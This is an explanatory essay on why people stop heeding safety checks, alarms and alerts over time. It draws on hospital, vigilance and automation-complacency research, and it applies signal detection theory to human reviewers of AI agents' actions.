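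Hospitals often still use the surgical safety checklist poorly years after adopting it. Fridrich, Imhof and Schwappach (2022), in *Compliance with the surgical safety checklist in Switzerland*, collected reports from 12 hospitals in 2020 and 2021, more than a decade after the WHO published the checklist. They describe both the frequency and the quality of its use as often low. Sendlhofer, Lumenta and colleagues (2018), in *Reality check of using the surgical safety checklist*, also cite numerous reports of poor implementation and limited improvement in patients' outcomes. This is weaker evidence of decay than the Ethiopian figures, because a hospital that uses a checklist badly after ten years may never have used it well. The Swiss data are also self-reported, and a record that a team went through a section does not show that anyone was listening.

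### Why prevention loses resources when it works

Fatigue and fading novelty affect the people who carry out a check, but managers decide how much time those people have. Managers are tempted to take time from upkeep, such as maintenance, training or documentation, because doing so raises output immediately. *Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems that Never Happened* (Repenning and Sterman, 2001) calls this the capability trap. The damage comes later, after a "grace period", because machines and skills take time to deteriorate.

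In this invented example, an insurance team has 100 hours a week. It spends 80 on claims and 20 on upkeep, which means training, fixing its tools and finding the causes of past errors. Those 20 hours are just enough to keep its speed at one claim per hour. For every 10 hours of weekly upkeep the team drops, its speed falls by 5% a month, starting the following month. Managers want more than 80 claims a week, so in month 1 the team halves its upkeep.

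| Month | Upkeep (hours) | Claims work (hours) | Claims per hour | Claims per week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 80 | 1.00 | 80 |
| 1 | 10 | 90 | 1.00 | 90 |
| 2 | 10 | 90 | 0.95 | 86 |
| 3 | 10 | 90 | 0.90 | 81 |
| 4 | 10 | 90 | 0.86 | 77 |
| 5 | 0 | 100 | 0.81 | 81 |
| 6 | 0 | 100 | 0.73 | 73 |
| 7 | 0 | 100 | 0.66 | 66 |

In month 4 output drops below where it started. The team repeats what worked before and drops the rest of its upkeep, which helps for one month. By month 7 it spends every hour on claims and completes fewer than it did at the beginning. If it now went back to 20 hours of upkeep, output would fall at once to about 48 claims a week and stay there. To recover its speed, the team would need more than 20 hours of upkeep, which would reduce output further before it improved.

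Managers may misread why output rises when they press staff to work harder. In Repenning and Sterman's example, managers ask each employee for six more productive hours a week. Staff find two by cutting breaks and four by quietly skipping training and improvement work. The managers see six hours' worth of extra output and conclude that people had been slacking. This overstates the effect of the pressure threefold, but staff have little reason to correct them.

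Prevention programmes can also lose funding because they succeed. In the early 1990s, a member of the maintenance programme team at the chemical company Du Pont predicted that once problems declined, managers would move people elsewhere and the problems would return. Company-wide cuts later weakened the programme. The title of Repenning and Sterman's paper comes from an engineer at a car company, who was explaining why employers reward people who rescue a failing project more than those who keep one from failing.

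Du Pont's results support the idea that upkeep saves money. Direct maintenance costs fell by an average of 20% at plants that adopted the programme by the end of 1993, and rose by 7% at 23 comparable plants that did not. At a BP refinery in Lima, Ohio, which used the same training, maintenance costs first rose by 30% over six months, but the average time between pump failures later increased from 12 months to 58. However, the plants were not assigned at random, and the Lima staff were also trying to save a refinery that BP planned to close. Repenning and Sterman base the wider theory on more than a dozen case studies and a simulation, which are better evidence of how the trap works than of how common it is.

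The grace period may be much longer for an oversight control than for a pump, which breaks when neglected. Neglecting a check does no visible harm until something dangerous arrives. Suppose a check keeps the yearly chance of a serious accident at 1%, and dropping it raises the chance to 3%. An organisation that keeps the check has a 95% chance of going five years without an accident. One that drops it still has an 86% chance, and after five accident-free years its managers would probably conclude that the check had been a waste of time.

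### Hours, months and years

| Time scale | Evidence | Mechanism it best supports | What restored compliance or slowed the fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours | Dai and colleagues, hand-washing within a shift | Fatigue, with secondary tasks suffering first | Time off between shifts |
| Months | Staats and colleagues after month 20; the Toronto unit; the Ethiopian checklist | Fading attention after a launch or training | A new monitoring period, in Toronto |
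| Years | Anand and colleagues, drug plants | Loss of routines without outside renewal | Inspections and acquisitions |

The longer the period studied, the weaker the evidence for why compliance decays. Over a few hours, the staff and measuring equipment stay the same. Over several years, people leave, managers change targets and the organisation may merge with another, and inspection records alone cannot show which of these changes loosened the routines. Anand attributes the decay at drug plants mainly to complacency, but the capability trap would produce the same records. So would staff turnover, since Repenning and Sterman expect improvements to fade sooner where staff change quickly. Pharma Manufacturing reports that the plants with the best records had senior managers who enforced the routines even under serious cost or delivery pressure, which is a hint in favour of the capability trap.

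The timing of a measurement can also hide a decline. An auditor who always visits in the morning will miss the fall in compliance later in a shift, and a trial that ends in its second month will measure compliance with a new rule near its peak. Staff also soon recognise visible auditors and comply more while they are there. The badge studies largely avoid this by recording everyone all the time, but the people in them know that a sensor is recording them. Compliance without any monitoring could well be lower, as it was in the units that switched the badges off.

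## Why do hospital staff stop responding to alarms?

A bedside alarm should sound only when something is wrong, unlike a hand-washing rule, which applies on every visit to a patient. But most hospital alarms need no action. Some come from a loose sensor. With others, the patient's heart rate or blood oxygen really has crossed a limit, but the patient is fine or recovers within seconds. According to UNC School of Nursing's *Modern monitoring systems contribute to alarm fatigue in hospitals*, Jessica Zègre-Hemsey and colleagues at the University of California, San Francisco counted more than 2.5 million bedside alarms in a single month.

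Alarm fatigue is a slower or absent response to alarms among people exposed to many that need no action. The name suggests that staff are worn out, but that is only one possible explanation. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, distinguish overload from desensitisation. Staff may also be tired, or they may have learned, correctly, that an alarm seldom matters. Each explanation implies a different remedy:

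| Explanation | What it predicts | Remedy it implies |
|---|---|---|
| Overload: staff lack the time or attention to sort the alarms | Response falls when alarms arrive together or the work is complex | Fewer uninformative alarms, simpler work |
| Desensitisation: repetition dulls the effect of a signal | Response to a new alert starts high and then falls, even if the alert is as useful as before | Change how the alert looks or sounds, retire old alerts |
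| Tiredness: staff flag during a shift | Response slows hour by hour and recovers after rest | Breaks, shorter shifts |
| Correct discounting: staff know that the alarm is probably harmless | Slow response to alarms that rarely matter, fast response to those that often do | Make alarms right more often, or quicker to check |

Several of these explanations can apply at once, and some observations fit all of them. For example, a nurse who is slow to answer a monitor that has sounded 80 times since lunch may be overloaded, desensitised to the sound, tired, or correct in judging that the alarm probably doesn't need a quick response.

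### What cameras in patients' rooms recorded

Bonafide and colleagues (2015), in *Association between exposure to nonactionable physiologic monitor alarms and response time*, noted that little evidence from hospitals showed that needless alarms slow staff down. They put up to six cameras in each patient's room at a children's hospital and filmed 36 nurses and 40 patients for 210 hours. Half the patients were in intensive care and half on a general ward.

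The researchers called an alarm actionable if it was accurate and led, or should have led, to treatment or a bedside consultation. Of the alarms about patients' conditions, 12.9% were actionable in intensive care and 1.0% on the ward.

They then looked at 647 potentially critical alarms that sounded while no clinician was in the room, and timed how long the nurse took to come in or look through the window. They compared each response time with the number of non-actionable alarms from the same patient in the previous two hours.

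| Non-actionable alarms in previous two hours | Intensive care, modelled response (minutes) | Ward, modelled response (minutes) | Ward, observed median (minutes) | Ward, time by which nurses had answered 75% (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–29 | 2.8 | 7.7 | 9.8 | 17.8 |
| 30–79 | 5.3 | 11.5 | 11.6 | 22.4 |
| 80 or more | 8.5 | 15.6 | 8.3 | 57.6 |

The modelled response times rise steadily in both places, but the observed times on the ward do not fit that pattern. After 80 or more needless alarms, nurses answered half of the new ones about as fast as ever and left a quarter for nearly an hour or longer. This looks more like nurses choosing which alarms to leave than slowing down overall, although it is based on only 58 alarms.

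Bonafide and colleagues had too small a sample to adjust for how busy the nurse was or how ill the patient was. They also sought out nurses whose patients had the most alarms, and filmed only during the day on weekdays. The nurses knew they were being filmed, and four of the 36 said this had made them respond faster. The researchers therefore say only that the result is consistent with alarm fatigue.

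The group's larger study, published in 2017, followed 38 nurses and 100 patients on one unit for 551 hours and analysed several factors together. Only 50 of the 11,745 alarms were actionable. This time the number of recent non-actionable alarms did not predict how fast nurses responded, according to Healio's *Nurse response time to alarms varies based on intuition* (2017). This result weakens the earlier finding considerably, because the earlier association could have come from workload or differences between patients.

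Other things did predict the response. Healio gives these adjusted median times:

- 4.4 minutes for nurses with less than a year's experience, and 8.8 for the rest.
- 6.3 minutes when no family member was in the room, and 11.7 when one was.
- 5.3 minutes for patients on the complex care service, and 11.1 for others.

Children's Hospital of Philadelphia's *How Can We Improve Nurse Response Times to Bedside Alarms?* adds that nurses responded fastest when the alarm signalled a lethal heart rhythm. They were also faster if they had only one patient, or had already responded to an alarm from the same patient. They became a little slower with each hour of the shift.

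Much of this delay looks like nurses giving less weight to alarms they expect to matter less. An unanswered alarm is less dangerous when a parent is at the bedside, because the parent can call for help. The hospital also reports that nurses took seven minutes on average to respond to an alarm, but less than one minute when the alarm was actionable. It concludes that they were very good at predicting which alarms would matter.

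That conclusion rests on at most 50 alarms, and the definition of "actionable" may make the nurses look better than they should. If the team used the same definition as in 2015, an alarm could count as actionable because a nurse arrived quickly and found something to treat. If the nurse had come ten minutes later, the patient might have recovered and the alarm might have counted as not actionable.

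The slowing of responses over the shift is the best evidence here for tiredness, and it matches the decline in hand-washing that Dai and colleagues measured. But nurses also get to know their patients during a shift and may learn which monitors to ignore. Comparing nurses who take on a new patient late in a shift with those who have had the same patient all day would help separate these explanations.

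In *Assessment of alarm fatigue among intensive care unit nurses*, Hohenwallner, Ufelmann and colleagues (2025) surveyed 70 nurses at a German university hospital. On an alarm fatigue scale from 0 to 36, nurses with more than a year in intensive care averaged 18.1 and newer ones 15.0, but the difference was not statistically significant. Even a real difference would be similarly ambiguous, because years of alarms may have dulled the experienced nurses' reactions or taught them which alarms can wait.

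But only six of the nurses with complete scores were new. The results are compatible with experienced nurses scoring anywhere from about 2 points lower to 8 points higher than new ones, so they are weak evidence against an effect of experience. The questionnaire also covers topics such as headaches, concentration and how the ward manages its alarms, which may have little to do with how fast a nurse reaches the bedside.

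### Does the same alert wear out?

Prescribing software also alerts doctors, with on-screen warnings about allergies and dangerous drug combinations, and reminders of vaccinations or tests that are due. The software logs every response, so researchers can track how doctors respond to the same alert over months.

Ancker and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million reminders and 326,000 drug alerts sent to 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York between 2010 and mid-2013. The typical clinician accepted 19% of reminders and almost none of the drug alerts. The likelihood of accepting a reminder was 30% lower for each additional reminder per visit, and 10% lower for each five-percentage-point increase in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient in the same year. It did not vary with the clinician's number of patients or visits.

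If extra reminders cause the drop, adding more can reduce the total number accepted. Clinicians received a median of 3.2 reminders per visit. If that rose to 4.2 and the acceptance rate fell by 30%, they would accept about 8% fewer reminders in total. However, the figures come from comparing different clinicians, and those who receive more reminders may differ in other ways, such as in how complicated their patients are.

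Ancker and colleagues see these results as evidence of overload. The effect of repeats also fits discounting, since a doctor who has already considered a warning about a patient learns little from seeing it again. When clinicians had overridden a drug alert the first time, meaning they went ahead despite it, they overrode 99.9% of its repeats for that patient, compared with 58.4% when they had accepted it.

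To test for desensitisation, the researchers tracked six newly introduced reminders. If repetition alone made clinicians less responsive, acceptance should have peaked early and then declined. This happened with only one, a flu vaccination reminder, and that decline may have another explanation, since many patients had probably been vaccinated elsewhere by late in the season. But six reminders is a small sample, and the clinicians already received thousands of reminders a year, so they may already have been largely desensitised.

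Embi and Leonard (2012), in *Evaluating alert fatigue over time to EHR-based clinical trial alerts*, followed 178 physicians who received alerts about patients who might qualify for a clinical trial. According to Ancker and colleagues' summary, the physicians' response rate fell from about 50% to about 35% over 36 weeks, a relative decline of roughly 1% a week. Health Data Management's *Study: Clinical Trial Alerts in EHRs Have Limitations* adds that referrals to the trial fell faster than responses did.

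This is better evidence of desensitisation than anything in the New York data, but physicians may instead have referred their most suitable patients early on, leaving less suitable ones for later alerts. The researchers chose at random which physicians received the alerts, but that does not rule out other changes over the 36 weeks.

*Temporal Change in Alert Override Rate* (Cha, Jung and colleagues, 2020), a much larger study, found a later and smaller change. It examined 2.7 million medication alerts sent to 993 doctors at a hospital in Seoul. The alerts appeared beside the prescription and did not interrupt the doctor. The override rate began to rise after a year and averaged 4.9 percentage points higher in the last six months than in the first twelve. The rise was greater among doctors who received more alerts. The number of alerts also rose after the first year, so overload could explain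 the change just as well as desensitisation.

Clinicians keep accepting some alerts at about the same rate for years. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* covers a warning that appears when a patient's genes affect how the body handles certain painkillers. Clinicians accepted between 60% and 66% of these warnings every year from 2020 to 2024, with no significant trend. Both the overload and the discounting explanations would predict this, because there were only 2,361 warnings in five years and each concerned a specific fact about the patient. Repetition may still desensitise clinicians to frequent alerts, but this does not seem inevitable.

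### When is it right to ignore an alarm?

In the 2017 video study, 50 of 11,745 alarms were actionable, which is 0.43%, or 1 in 235. Going to the bedside at once is worthwhile only if

probability that the alarm is actionable × harm avoided by going at once > cost of leaving other work

At these odds, responding immediately to every alarm is worthwhile only if the harm avoided when an alarm is actionable is more than 235 times the harm done by an interruption. If each interruption takes two minutes of care from other patients, an immediate response to an actionable alarm has to be worth nearly eight hours of care. It easily is if the patient's heart has stopped, but probably not if the patient's blood oxygen has dipped briefly and a nurse will be back in ten minutes.

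Staff may also be unable to answer every alarm. The study recorded about 21 alarms per patient per hour. If each took two minutes to answer, a nurse would spend 43 minutes of every hour on one patient's alarms, unless a single visit dealt with several or someone was already in the room.

Nurses know something about each alarm, so they don't have to treat every alarm as equally likely to be actionable. Suppose a nurse can pick out 500 of the 11,745 alarms as worrying, and these include 45 of the 50 that are actionable. A worrying alarm then has a 9% chance of being actionable, so responding is worthwhile if the harm avoided by answering an actionable alarm is more than about 11 times the burden of answering any alarm. Each of the other 11,245 alarms has a 0.04% chance, so the harm avoided would have to be about 2,250 times the burden. If it is actually 500 times the burden, the best policy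 is to answer the worrying alarms at once and let the rest wait.

That policy still leaves five actionable alarms waiting. An investigator who looked into one of them would find that a nurse had ignored an alarm from a patient in trouble, and would probably call it alarm fatigue. So no one can tell from a single bad outcome whether the nurse's policy was wrong.

*The heuristics of nurse responsiveness to critical patient monitor and ventilator alarms* (Joshi, van de Mortel and colleagues, 2017) found that nurses do sort alarms in this way. The study used about 2,400 hours of video from the rooms of ten premature babies in a Dutch hospital. When the nurse was out of the room, someone came within 90 seconds for only 26% of critical alarms. Nurses were more likely to come for a slow heartbeat than for low oxygen, and more likely to come when an alarm lasted longer. They also came faster for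 babies who were clinically unstable than for those with chronic illnesses. Half of the low-oxygen alarms stopped within ten seconds, before a nurse could usually have arrived.

The way doctors treat medication alerts is harder to defend. Ancker and colleagues cite clinician override rates of 49% to 96%. Prescribers at the University Hospitals Leuven in Belgium overrode 88.2% of 38,409 warnings about "very severe" drug interactions, according to *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system*.

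Many overrides are sensible. In *Clinical Decision Support Systems for Drug Allergy Checking*, Légat, Van Laere and colleagues (2018) blame high override rates on overly broad alerts and outdated allergy records. They found only one study of what happened to patients afterwards, which concluded that overridden allergy alerts seldom led to harm.

But if doctors were correctly judging which warnings to ignore, they should override far fewer of the most serious ones. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* reports that in 2023 clinicians overrode 98.5% of alerts about life-threatening allergic reactions and 98.9% of those about milder ones. Unless almost all the records of life-threatening allergies were wrong or irrelevant, this looks like habit. Fierce Healthcare's *Alert fatigue, overrides remain a safety threat* reports that outpatient clinicians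 in the Boston area overrode 52% of about 157,000 alerts, and that only 53% of those overrides were clinically appropriate, so clinicians wrongly dismissed about a quarter of all the alerts.

Staff can thus start by rightly discounting most alarms and end up discounting all of them out of habit. Once they stop reading the alerts, they cannot notice when the alerts become more accurate. The same is true of people who stop reading permission prompts.

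### Do staff respond better when there are fewer alarms?

If overload or discounting is the main problem, removing needless alarms should help, and hospitals can remove many of them. *Improving the Quality of Nursing Care Through Clinical Alarm Management*, a review of such efforts in intensive care, includes a project that adjusted the alarm limits for heart rate and breathing by 15% and cut non-actionable alarms by 43% without compromising patients' safety.

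In the unit from the 2017 video study, a cut of that size would give nurses more time, which helps with overload, but they would still have good reason to discount most alarms. If the unit removed 43% of its non-actionable alarms and kept all 50 actionable ones, the chance that an alarm was actionable would rise only from 1 in 235 to 1 in 134. To make one alarm in ten actionable, the unit would have to remove 96% of the non-actionable ones.

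This may be why such projects often have disappointing results. A transplant and cardiac intensive care unit changed its monitors' default settings, and alarms fell 24%, from 64,500 to 49,319. *Changes in Default Alarm Settings and Standard In-Service are Insufficient* reports that this was not enough to improve alarm fatigue, though the researchers judged fatigue by nurses' attitudes and did not time their responses to alarms.

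*Testing physiologic monitor alarm customization software to reduce alarm rates* (Ruppel, De Vaux and colleagues, 2018) describes a trial in a 56-bed unit of software that helps nurses set alarm limits for each patient. Some types of alarm became less frequent, but low-oxygen alarms did not. Fewer nurses said afterwards that staff had ignored an important alarm. This is encouraging, but it relies on the nurses' own accounts, and two of the researchers worked for Philips, which makes the monitors.

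In studies that do count responses, the rate of effective responses can rise simply because a smaller share of alarms is false, even if staff behave no differently. In *Effectiveness of application of a manual for improvement of alarms management*, researchers gave intensive care nurses training and a manual. False alarms fell from 79.5% of all alarms to 48.9%, and effective responses rose from 38.9% to 46.9%. If nurses had responded effectively to 60% of real alarms and 34% of false ones both before and after the training, the change in the mix of alarms would account for the whole improvement.

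The same arithmetic applies to a hospital mentioned by Ancker and colleagues, where pharmacists' override rate fell from 93% to 86% after the hospital retired irrelevant drug alerts. Suppose pharmacists override 93 alerts in 100, and the hospital removes 50 that they always overrode. If they treat the remaining 50 as before, they will override 43 of them, or 86%. To show that people have become more responsive, researchers would need to compare responses to the same kinds of important alerts before and after the change.

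The clearest improvement in response times came from a smartwatch that helped nurses triage alarms and made each one quicker to check. In *Faster clinical response to the onset of adverse events*, the median response time to actionable alarms fell from 8.1 minutes to 3.3, and the median number of alarms sounding fell from 11 to 3. Responses to non-actionable alarms sped up by almost the same proportion, from 3.6 minutes to 1.6, so better selection of the alarms that mattered does not fully explain the change. The researchers attribute the faster checks to the reduced effort each one took, which is a factor in the discounting formula.

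## Why do reviewers miss rare errors?

People who screen luggage, read scans or review an AI agent's actions have to find rare harmful items without the kind of alarm that alerts hospital staff. Psychologists have studied such tasks since the Second World War. They have found that people detect less the longer they watch, miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, and check a machine less when they have other work to do.

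### Long watches

During the Second World War, British airborne radar operators searched for German submarines on long flights over the Bay of Biscay. They were well trained and had strong reasons to try hard, but they missed more signals the longer they watched, according to the National Academies' *Vigilance and Target Detection*. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to investigate.

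Mackworth (1948) had volunteers watch a pointer that moved around a blank dial, one step every second, and report when it occasionally skipped a step. Shalev, in *Mackworth's clock is still ticking*, gives the rate as 12 skips in 20 minutes, or about 1% of the moves. Detection fell by about 10% in the first half hour and then more slowly over the rest of a two-hour session.

This decline in the detection of rare signals over the course of a watching task is called the vigilance decrement. Many later experiments have also found it, usually with a steep early drop. The National Academies report that the decline is typically complete within 20 to 35 minutes, and that at least half of it happens in the first 15.

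Mackworth's volunteers could still see the skips. Their performance recovered fully after a half-hour break, and it rose sharply when a telephone message an hour into the task urged them to try harder. In *The vigilance decrement*, a review of 75 years of this research, Klein and Feltmate (2025) attribute the improvement after the message to the interruption rather than the encouragement, because urging people to be especially attentive had no effect.

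The vigilance decrement is a bigger worry for someone who watches an agent run than for someone who answers its permission prompts. A skipped step passes in a second, whereas a prompt stays on the screen until someone answers it. Klein and Feltmate cite a 1971 summary in which the psychologist Donald Broadbent concluded that detection does not decline when signals stay in view. However, a person can still answer a prompt without reading it.

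### Rare targets

In an experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues (2005), people searched images for a target. They missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. Unlike the vigilance decrement, this low-prevalence effect depends on how often targets appear, and it can affect a reviewer who has just started.

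Training does not remove it. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites studies that found the effect in radiologists and airport screeners.

People miss extremely rare targets even more often. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes data from a game in which players looked for 78 kinds of illegal item. They spotted 92% of the targets that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. *The ultra-rare-item effect* (2014) reports that detection rose with the logarithm of a target's frequency, so each tenfold drop in frequency lowered detection by about the same number of percentage points. Players also had little practice at recognising the rarest items, which may explain part of the difference.

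A reviewer can therefore have a good overall catch rate and still be poor at catching the most unusual kind of harm.

### How a reviewer can miss more without becoming less able

Signal detection theory, which psychologists began applying to watch-keeping in the early 1960s, offers an explanation. In this theory, each item looks more or less suspicious to the reviewer, who can't perfectly separate harmful items from harmless ones. Harmful items look more suspicious on average, but some look less suspicious than some harmless ones. The reviewer flags every item that looks more suspicious than a certain cut-off.

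In the model, a reviewer's catch rate depends on both their sensitivity and their cut-off. Sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", is how well the reviewer can tell harmful items from harmless ones. It is measured as the distance between the average suspiciousness of the two groups, in standard deviations. The cut-off is how suspicious an item must seem before the reviewer acts.

The best cut-off depends on the base rate, *p*, and on what each kind of mistake costs. For any item, the likelihood ratio is the chance of seeing that much suspiciousness in a harmful item divided by the chance of seeing it in a harmless one. A reviewer who wants to minimise the total cost of mistakes should flag the item if its likelihood ratio is greater than

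[(1 − p) / p] × [cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss]

When half the items are harmful and the costs are equal, this threshold is 1. When only 1% are harmful, it rises to 99, so the reviewer needs much stronger evidence before flagging anything. A nurse deciding whether to go to the bedside when an alarm sounds faces the same trade-off.

Suppose that suspiciousness follows a bell curve for each group, with the same spread, and that the harmless items average 0 and the harmful ones 2. Sensitivity is then d′ = 2, and the best cut-off is

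d′/2 + ln(threshold)/d′

With a threshold of 1, the cut-off is 1. With a threshold of 99, it is 1 + 4.6/2, or about 3.3. The table shows what a reviewer with the same ability should do in four situations.

| Base rate | Cost of a miss, in false alarms | Best cut-off | Catch rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 1.0 | 84% | 16% |
| 1% | 1 | 3.3 | 10% | 0.05% |
| 1% | 99 | 1.0 | 84% | 16% |
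| 0.3% | 99 | 1.6 | 65% | 5% |

In the second row, a catch rate of 10% is the best this reviewer can do, even though it looks like negligence. Among 10,000 items, 100 of them harmful, the reviewer makes about 95 mistakes: 90 misses and 5 false alarms. With the old cut-off of 1, the reviewer would catch 84 of the harmful items but wrongly flag nearly 1,600 harmless ones. If misses and false alarms are equally bad, though, the review is hardly worth doing, since flagging nothing would lead to only 100 mistakes.

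If a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, that offsets the rarity of harmful items, and the best catch rate returns to 84%. The organisation then has to accept about 19 false alarms for each harmful item caught.

The last row shows what should happen if the items then become safer. The best catch rate drops to 65%, but fewer harmful items get through, about 10 in every 10,000 items instead of 16, because harmful items are much rarer. A falling catch rate can therefore be the right response to a falling base rate, if the reviewer knows the base rate and weighs the trade-offs as the organisation would.

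Reviewers often have reason to weigh false alarms and misses differently from their organisation. They have to deal with a false alarm immediately, while a miss may come to light months later or never. If a miss is 99 times worse than a false alarm for the organisation, but a reviewer treats the two as equally bad, the reviewer will catch 10% of harmful items when the organisation needs 84%.

### Do people really move their cut-off?

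People do shift their cut-off, mostly in the direction that is best under the model. In a 1969 experiment that Klein and Feltmate describe, Alan Baddeley and Peter Colquhoun showed volunteers a row of six disks every two seconds and asked them to report any row with one slightly larger disk. Between 2% and 36% of rows contained one, depending on the condition. When such rows were more common, volunteers detected more of them and raised more false alarms, which is what a lower cut-off produces.

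*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications on visual search. Each compared a condition in which 40–60% of trials had a target with one in which 1–30% did. When targets were rare, people's cut-offs for reporting one were stricter by 1.8 standard deviations on average, a very large effect. Their ability to tell whether a target was present did not reliably change.

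The true shift is probably smaller than 1.8. Small studies reported larger shifts than big ones, which often happens when journals prefer striking results. Caruso and colleagues also could get usable data for fewer than half of the roughly 140 eligible comparisons. The direction of the shift is much less doubtful, since they expect almost any future study to find a stricter cut-off.

Wolfe's volunteers may have moved their cut-off less than was optimal under the model. When half the images had a target, they missed 7% of targets. If they also wrongly reported a target in 7% of empty images, their d′ was about 3. With that d′, they would have made the fewest mistakes at 1% prevalence by missing about half the targets, but they missed 30%. They behaved as though a miss were about six times as bad as a false alarm. A cut-off based on that ratio would still be far too strict for an airport.

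Feedback makes the shift larger. In Caruso and colleagues' analysis, people who learned after each trial whether they had been right moved their cut-off by about one standard deviation more than people who got no feedback. Most of the time they learn that they were right to report nothing, so they soon realise that targets are rare. In one experiment on spotting road hazards, the low-prevalence effect appeared only when people received feedback. Feedback can have the opposite effect when people get it during practice with frequent targets.

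Laboratory studies may therefore exaggerate the problem for reviewers who seldom find out whether they were right. In some tasks where people sort items one at a time without feedback, their cut-off even moves the other way, and they count more borderline cases as targets when real ones become rare. But this reversal was weak or absent in the applied tasks that Caruso and colleagues discuss. A reviewer of an AI agent's actions also gets a kind of feedback whenever nothing bad follows an approval.

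Some misses have other causes. People may stop searching too soon because they have learned that long searches usually find nothing, or they may press the "absent" button out of habit. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, argue that drifting attention is the main cause. They recorded how often 60 people's minds wandered during searches for targets that appeared in 10% or 50% of trials. But if mind wandering were the whole explanation, measured sensitivity should also fall, because a person who isn't looking cannot tell a target from anything else. Caruso and colleagues' data are consistent with a small fall in sensitivity, but not a large one.

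### Stricter, less able, or not looking?

Measuring false alarms as well as catches can separate these explanations. Both rates drop when a reviewer starts to require more evidence before flagging an item. If a reviewer instead gets worse at telling harmful items from harmless ones but keeps the same cut-off, catches drop while false alarms stay level or rise. *Beyond detection rate* criticises vigilance studies for relying on detection rates alone, which cannot distinguish the two explanations.

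Suppose that a reviewer's catch rate falls from 84% to about 50% over an afternoon. Here are three possible reasons:

| What happened | Catch rate | False-alarm rate | Calculated d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the afternoon | 84% | 16% | 2.0 |
| The cut-off became stricter | 50% | 2% | 2.0 |
| The reviewer became less able to tell items apart | 50% | 16% | 1.0 |
| The reviewer stopped looking at 4 items in 10 | 50% | 10% | 1.3 |

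In the last row, the reviewer judges items exactly as well as before whenever they look at them, but the calculation suggests that sensitivity has dropped and the cut-off has tightened. Klein and Feltmate warn that researchers can easily draw this false conclusion.

They also describe a problem with very low false-alarm rates. If a reviewer raises no false alarms in the first hour, the rate cannot fall in the second, so a stricter cut-off lowers only the catch rate, which looks like lost sensitivity. In an experiment by Thomson and colleagues, people watched for words that named four-legged animals. Sensitivity seemed to fall over time when the researchers counted every response. One group also saw the names of animals without four legs, which were easy to mistake for targets. But when the researchers compared only these words with the real targets, the apparent loss disappeared and the stricter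 cut-off remained.

Researchers have disagreed since 1963 about how much of the vigilance decrement is lost sensitivity. In a 1979 experiment, Raja Parasuraman found a loss only when sounds came quickly, at 30 a minute, and people had to compare each one with a remembered standard. See and colleagues later analysed 138 experimental conditions and found losses in many kinds of task. Thomson and colleagues replied that much of the apparent loss could be an artefact, and others accused Thomson's group of ignoring large parts of the literature.

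A newer method varies how obvious the targets are. A strict reviewer still catches the blatant ones and misses the doubtful ones, while a reviewer who isn't looking misses both. If sensitivity has fallen, the catch rate rises less steeply as the targets get more obvious. The first study to use this method on the vigilance decrement found all three changes. However, *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, 2025) reports that later studies have found reliable evidence only for a stricter cut-off and lapses of attention. Klein and Feltmate agree that many reported losses of sensitivity may not be real, but think it would be wrong to dismiss them all.

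Some of the decline in detection comes from a shifted cut-off, some from inattention, and some, at least in fast tasks that rely on memory, probably from lost sensitivity. Part of the shift may be ordinary learning. Volunteers tend to begin a session expecting more targets than they will get, and they become stricter as they learn the true rate. An analysis of 30 studies, which Klein and Feltmate cite, found strong support for this explanation.

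The remedy depends on the cause. A reviewer who requires too much evidence before flagging a command needs a different estimate of how common errors are or how much harm a missed one does. That will not help a reviewer who cannot tell dangerous commands from safe ones. If told to be careful, that reviewer will simply raise more false alarms.

### Checking a machine that usually works

A reviewer who checks a machine also has to decide how often to look. Automation complacency means checking a machine less when it has usually been right. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) ran the first experiment to measure its effect on performance, reported in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*. Forty people operated a computer flight simulation for four 30-minute sessions. They steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automated system monitored for malfunctions, and they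 were supposed to notice any that the system missed.

For some participants, the system's reliability stayed constant, at either a high or a low level. For others, it alternated between the two every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, participants whose system had constant reliability were substantially worse than the others at noticing failures.

In a second experiment, people whose only task was to watch the system detected failures very efficiently, whether or not its reliability was constant. The complacency appeared when people had other tasks to do at the same time, which is normal for someone who uses an AI agent in order to get on with something else.

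It is sensible to check a reliable machine somewhat less. But the constant-reliability condition included people whose system was consistently poor, and they had good reason to watch it closely. It seems a steady routine can make people less watchful even when the machine is unreliable.

The laboratory task was short and its simulated crashes hurt nobody, but *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a later review, finds complacency in experts as well as novices and concludes that simple practice does not overcome it. The review also concludes that automation bias affects teams as well as individuals, and that training and instructions do not prevent it. In flight-simulator studies cited by the World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox*, professional pilots followed a faulty prompt or failed to act on a problem the system had missed about 55% of the time, even though information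 that would have revealed the error was available.

These findings weaken the case for any rule that, like the EU's AI Act, asks overseers to be aware of automation bias. Awareness may have other benefits, but the evidence suggests it is unlikely to keep people checking.

### The ironies of automation

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that designers automate industrial processes because they consider human operators unreliable, but then leave the operators the tasks that the designers could not work out how to automate. The operators are left to watch the machine and take over when it fails.

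Mackworth had shown that people are poorly suited to the first job. The second requires skills that fade without use. Machines also tend to fail in unusual conditions, so an operator with little recent practice must suddenly be better than average. Bainbridge pointed out that the operators of her time had learned by running their plants by hand, and that their successors would not have this experience. She concluded that the most successful systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may require the greatest investment in training.

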